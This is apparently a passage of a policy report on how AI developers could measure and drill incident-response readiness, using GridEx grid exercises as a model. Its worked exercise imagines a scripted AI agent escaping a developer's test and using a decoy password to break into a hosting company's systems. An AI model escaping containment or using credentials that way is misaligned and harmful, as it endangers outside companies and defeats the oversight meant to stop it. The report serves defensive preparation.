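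GridEx VIII took place in November 2025. More than 370 organisations tested their emergency plans at the same time over two days, and a tabletop exercise followed on the third (American Public Power Association, 2025). RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) reports that the scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats.

AI developers could learn most from how participants follow up between exercises. After GridEx VII in 2023, the organisers drew up an action plan, and the executives met again the following March to agree on the recommendations. Daily Energy Insider reported that several companies had by then begun to carry out some of them.

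Earlier reports had recommended bringing in more small utilities and more Canadian companies. In the 2025 exercise, participation by small and medium-sized utilities rose by 70%, and Canadian participation also rose, SecurityWeek reports. NERC published its lessons from that exercise on 2 March 2026, with improvements planned for the next one in 2027, according to the American Public Power Association.

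It is harder to tell whether the industry would now respond faster. The 2023 recommendations included keeping voice and data links open and improving coordination between industry and federal governments in a large crisis. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* reports that two years later NERC again recommended better communication, this time between the organisations that oversee regional grids and the council through which utility executives deal with the government. The old weakness may have persisted, or a new scenario may have exposed a different one. Unlike attendance figures, response times from repeated drills could settle that.

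GridEx is held every two years, which would be far too long a gap for AI developers, whose systems can change within days. Its dates are also published in advance, so it can't test whether anyone would respond to an unexpected call on a weekend.

### Measuring readiness

Four of the useful measures are times, and each needs a precise start and finish.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Easy mistake |
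|---|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledge | The page goes out | A named person confirms | Counting an automatic reply |
| Time to usable access | The responder takes the call | They open a current log from the affected system | Stopping when someone creates the account |
| Time to halt a run | Someone decides to stop it | The last part of the job stops acting | Counting only the model's output |
| Time to match indicators | One company submits a trace | Both companies know they share it | Leaving out planted matches that nobody found |

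The time from alert to decision needs a clock of its own, because a fast halting tool can't make up for a slow decision.

The fifth measure is the share of calls that were false alarms, where responders found nothing that needed a response. A low share saves responders' time, but it can also mean that engineers are waiting too long to call. Suppose engineers call the team 40 times a year and 30 of the calls are false. If each false call occupies three responders for two hours, the false calls take 30 × 3 × 2 = 180 hours, or about one person's working month. Managers complain, so engineers start waiting for stronger evidence. The next year, false calls drop to 10 and real calls stay at 10, which lowers the false alarm share from 75% to 50%, but two of the real calls come six hours late.

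#### What a median hides

Members should publish the share of calls that met the deadline, the slowest time and the number of calls nobody answered, because the median response time that organisations tend to report can hide failures. The median is the middle value when the results are in order. Suppose ten call-out tests produce these times to acknowledge, in minutes: 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 95 and no answer at all. The median is 7.5 minutes, which is within a 15-minute target, but two of the ten calls missed the target. In a real incident, the unanswered call would have left an agent running until someone noticed. If both failures came on a Sunday night, the team has a problem with weekend cover that the median doesn't show.

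Reporting each step's success rate separately can make the whole response look more reliable than it is. A response might need five steps to work in a row, from paging responders to halting the system. If each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five work only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

#### Why a few drills prove little

A team that fails one drill in five would still pass five in a row 33% of the time (0.8⁵). To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, members would need 59 successes in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Weekly call-out tests would reach that number in a little over a year. Quarterly live drills would take almost 15 years, by which time the systems and people tested in the first drills would have been replaced.

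This calculation also assumes that drills resemble real emergencies, which are probably harder. A single successful drill therefore shows only that the response can work. Live drills are much better at finding faults than at proving reliability, and a single failure is worth acting on straight away.

### A worked exercise

The following live drill shows how organisers could measure the value of preparation. All the times are illustrative.

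A scripted agent simulates an escape from a developer's test and uses a decoy password to enter a hosting company's systems. In the unprepared version, the developer and the host have no agreement with each other or with any responders. In the prepared version, both have signed the shared team's contract, the responders have accounts at both companies that have been tested, and a response centre has the phone number of every developer's duty officer. The host's own staff can't tell which passwords to cancel until responders arrive.

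| Step | Unprepared | Prepared | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9 hours | 9 hours | A contract doesn't raise an alert |
| Escalation | 1 hour | 1 hour | Depends on the host's own staff |
| Mobilisation | 8 hours | 1 hour | No terms to negotiate or accounts to create |
| Containment at the host | 3 hours | 3 hours | The same passwords need cancelling |
| Attribution | 39 hours | 7 hours | Duty officers answer the centre within an hour |
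| Containment at the developer | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | Depends on the developer's own halting tool |
| Finding other victims | 6 hours | 6 hours | Someone has to read the agent's records |
| Notification | 12 hours | 1 hour | Responders may send warnings without further approval |

The rows don't add up to a total because some steps overlap. Attribution starts with the host's alert at hour 9 and continues while responders arrive and cancel passwords. In both versions, responders find the developer's hostname in the logs four hours after they start work. In the unprepared version, the host then writes to each developer's general address and waits 26 hours for the right one to reply.

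Without preparation, the host is safe after 21 hours (9 + 1 + 8 + 3), the developer stops the run after 48.5 hours, and the remaining victims are warned after 66.5 hours. With preparation, these times fall to 14, 16.5 and 23.5 hours.

Preparation saves the host seven hours, but a monitor that raised the alert after one hour instead of nine would save eight and would not require a contract.

The hours saved may also come too late to prevent some of the harm. If the script is due to gain administrator access at the host after 12 hours, it succeeds in both versions. The prepared response still protects others, because the developer stops the run 32 hours sooner. Organisers should therefore record how far the script has got at each point, as well as the time.

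People who have traced the script once will trace it faster the second time, which makes a fair comparison difficult. The organisers could instead use two similar pairs of companies, one for each version. The lawyers in the unprepared version should negotiate a real contract, because guessing how long that takes would mean assuming much of the result.

### Signs that the arrangement is failing

Most failures leave signs that members can check for between drills.

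| Failure | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has ever run the plan | It names a tool the company has replaced | Carry out one step, picked at random, with the real tool |
| Credentials have expired | A responder last logged in months ago | Have every responder open a log each month |
| Responders lack authority | In exercises they say they would have to ask someone | Ask the duty officer to halt a harmless run alone |
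| Contacts have left | Messages bounce or go unanswered | Ring every number at an odd hour |
| Staff have stopped calling | Severe alerts hold steady while calls fall | Review the alerts that led to no call |
| Everyone knows when drills are coming | Results are much worse in surprise tests | Vary the day and keep it secret |

OpenAI's experience shows that a written plan is weak evidence that a company will respond well to an incident. The company told the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI developers on safety, that it had formal response plans with escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotas. The institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) reproduces the answer. OpenAI had the people and the rota in place the following June, but on-call staff let the suspicious test run continue. An exercise using that situation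 might have shown that they needed a stricter rule for stopping.

A security team can easily miss a lack of authority if its engineers rehearse only the technical steps. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024), on a national exercise focused on food and agriculture, finds that organisations with maturing plans still discover failures where their technical and business responses meet. At an AI developer, the two meet when an engineer wants to stop a training run and a research manager wants to finish it. The manager should therefore take part in the drill, which should involve a run that someone would not want to lose.

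False alarms can gradually discourage people from calling without anyone noticing. An engineer whose last three calls came to nothing may hesitate to make a fourth. The team can help by thanking people for reasonable calls and explaining what it found, and false alarms should not count in anyone's performance review. Call-out tests also add to the burden, so members should keep them short and give people time off after a night-time test.

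Members may need to announce a large live drill so that research teams can protect their work. They can also hold smaller surprise tests and compare the results. If responders get usable access in 20 minutes when they know the date but need three hours when they don't, three hours is the figure to plan around.
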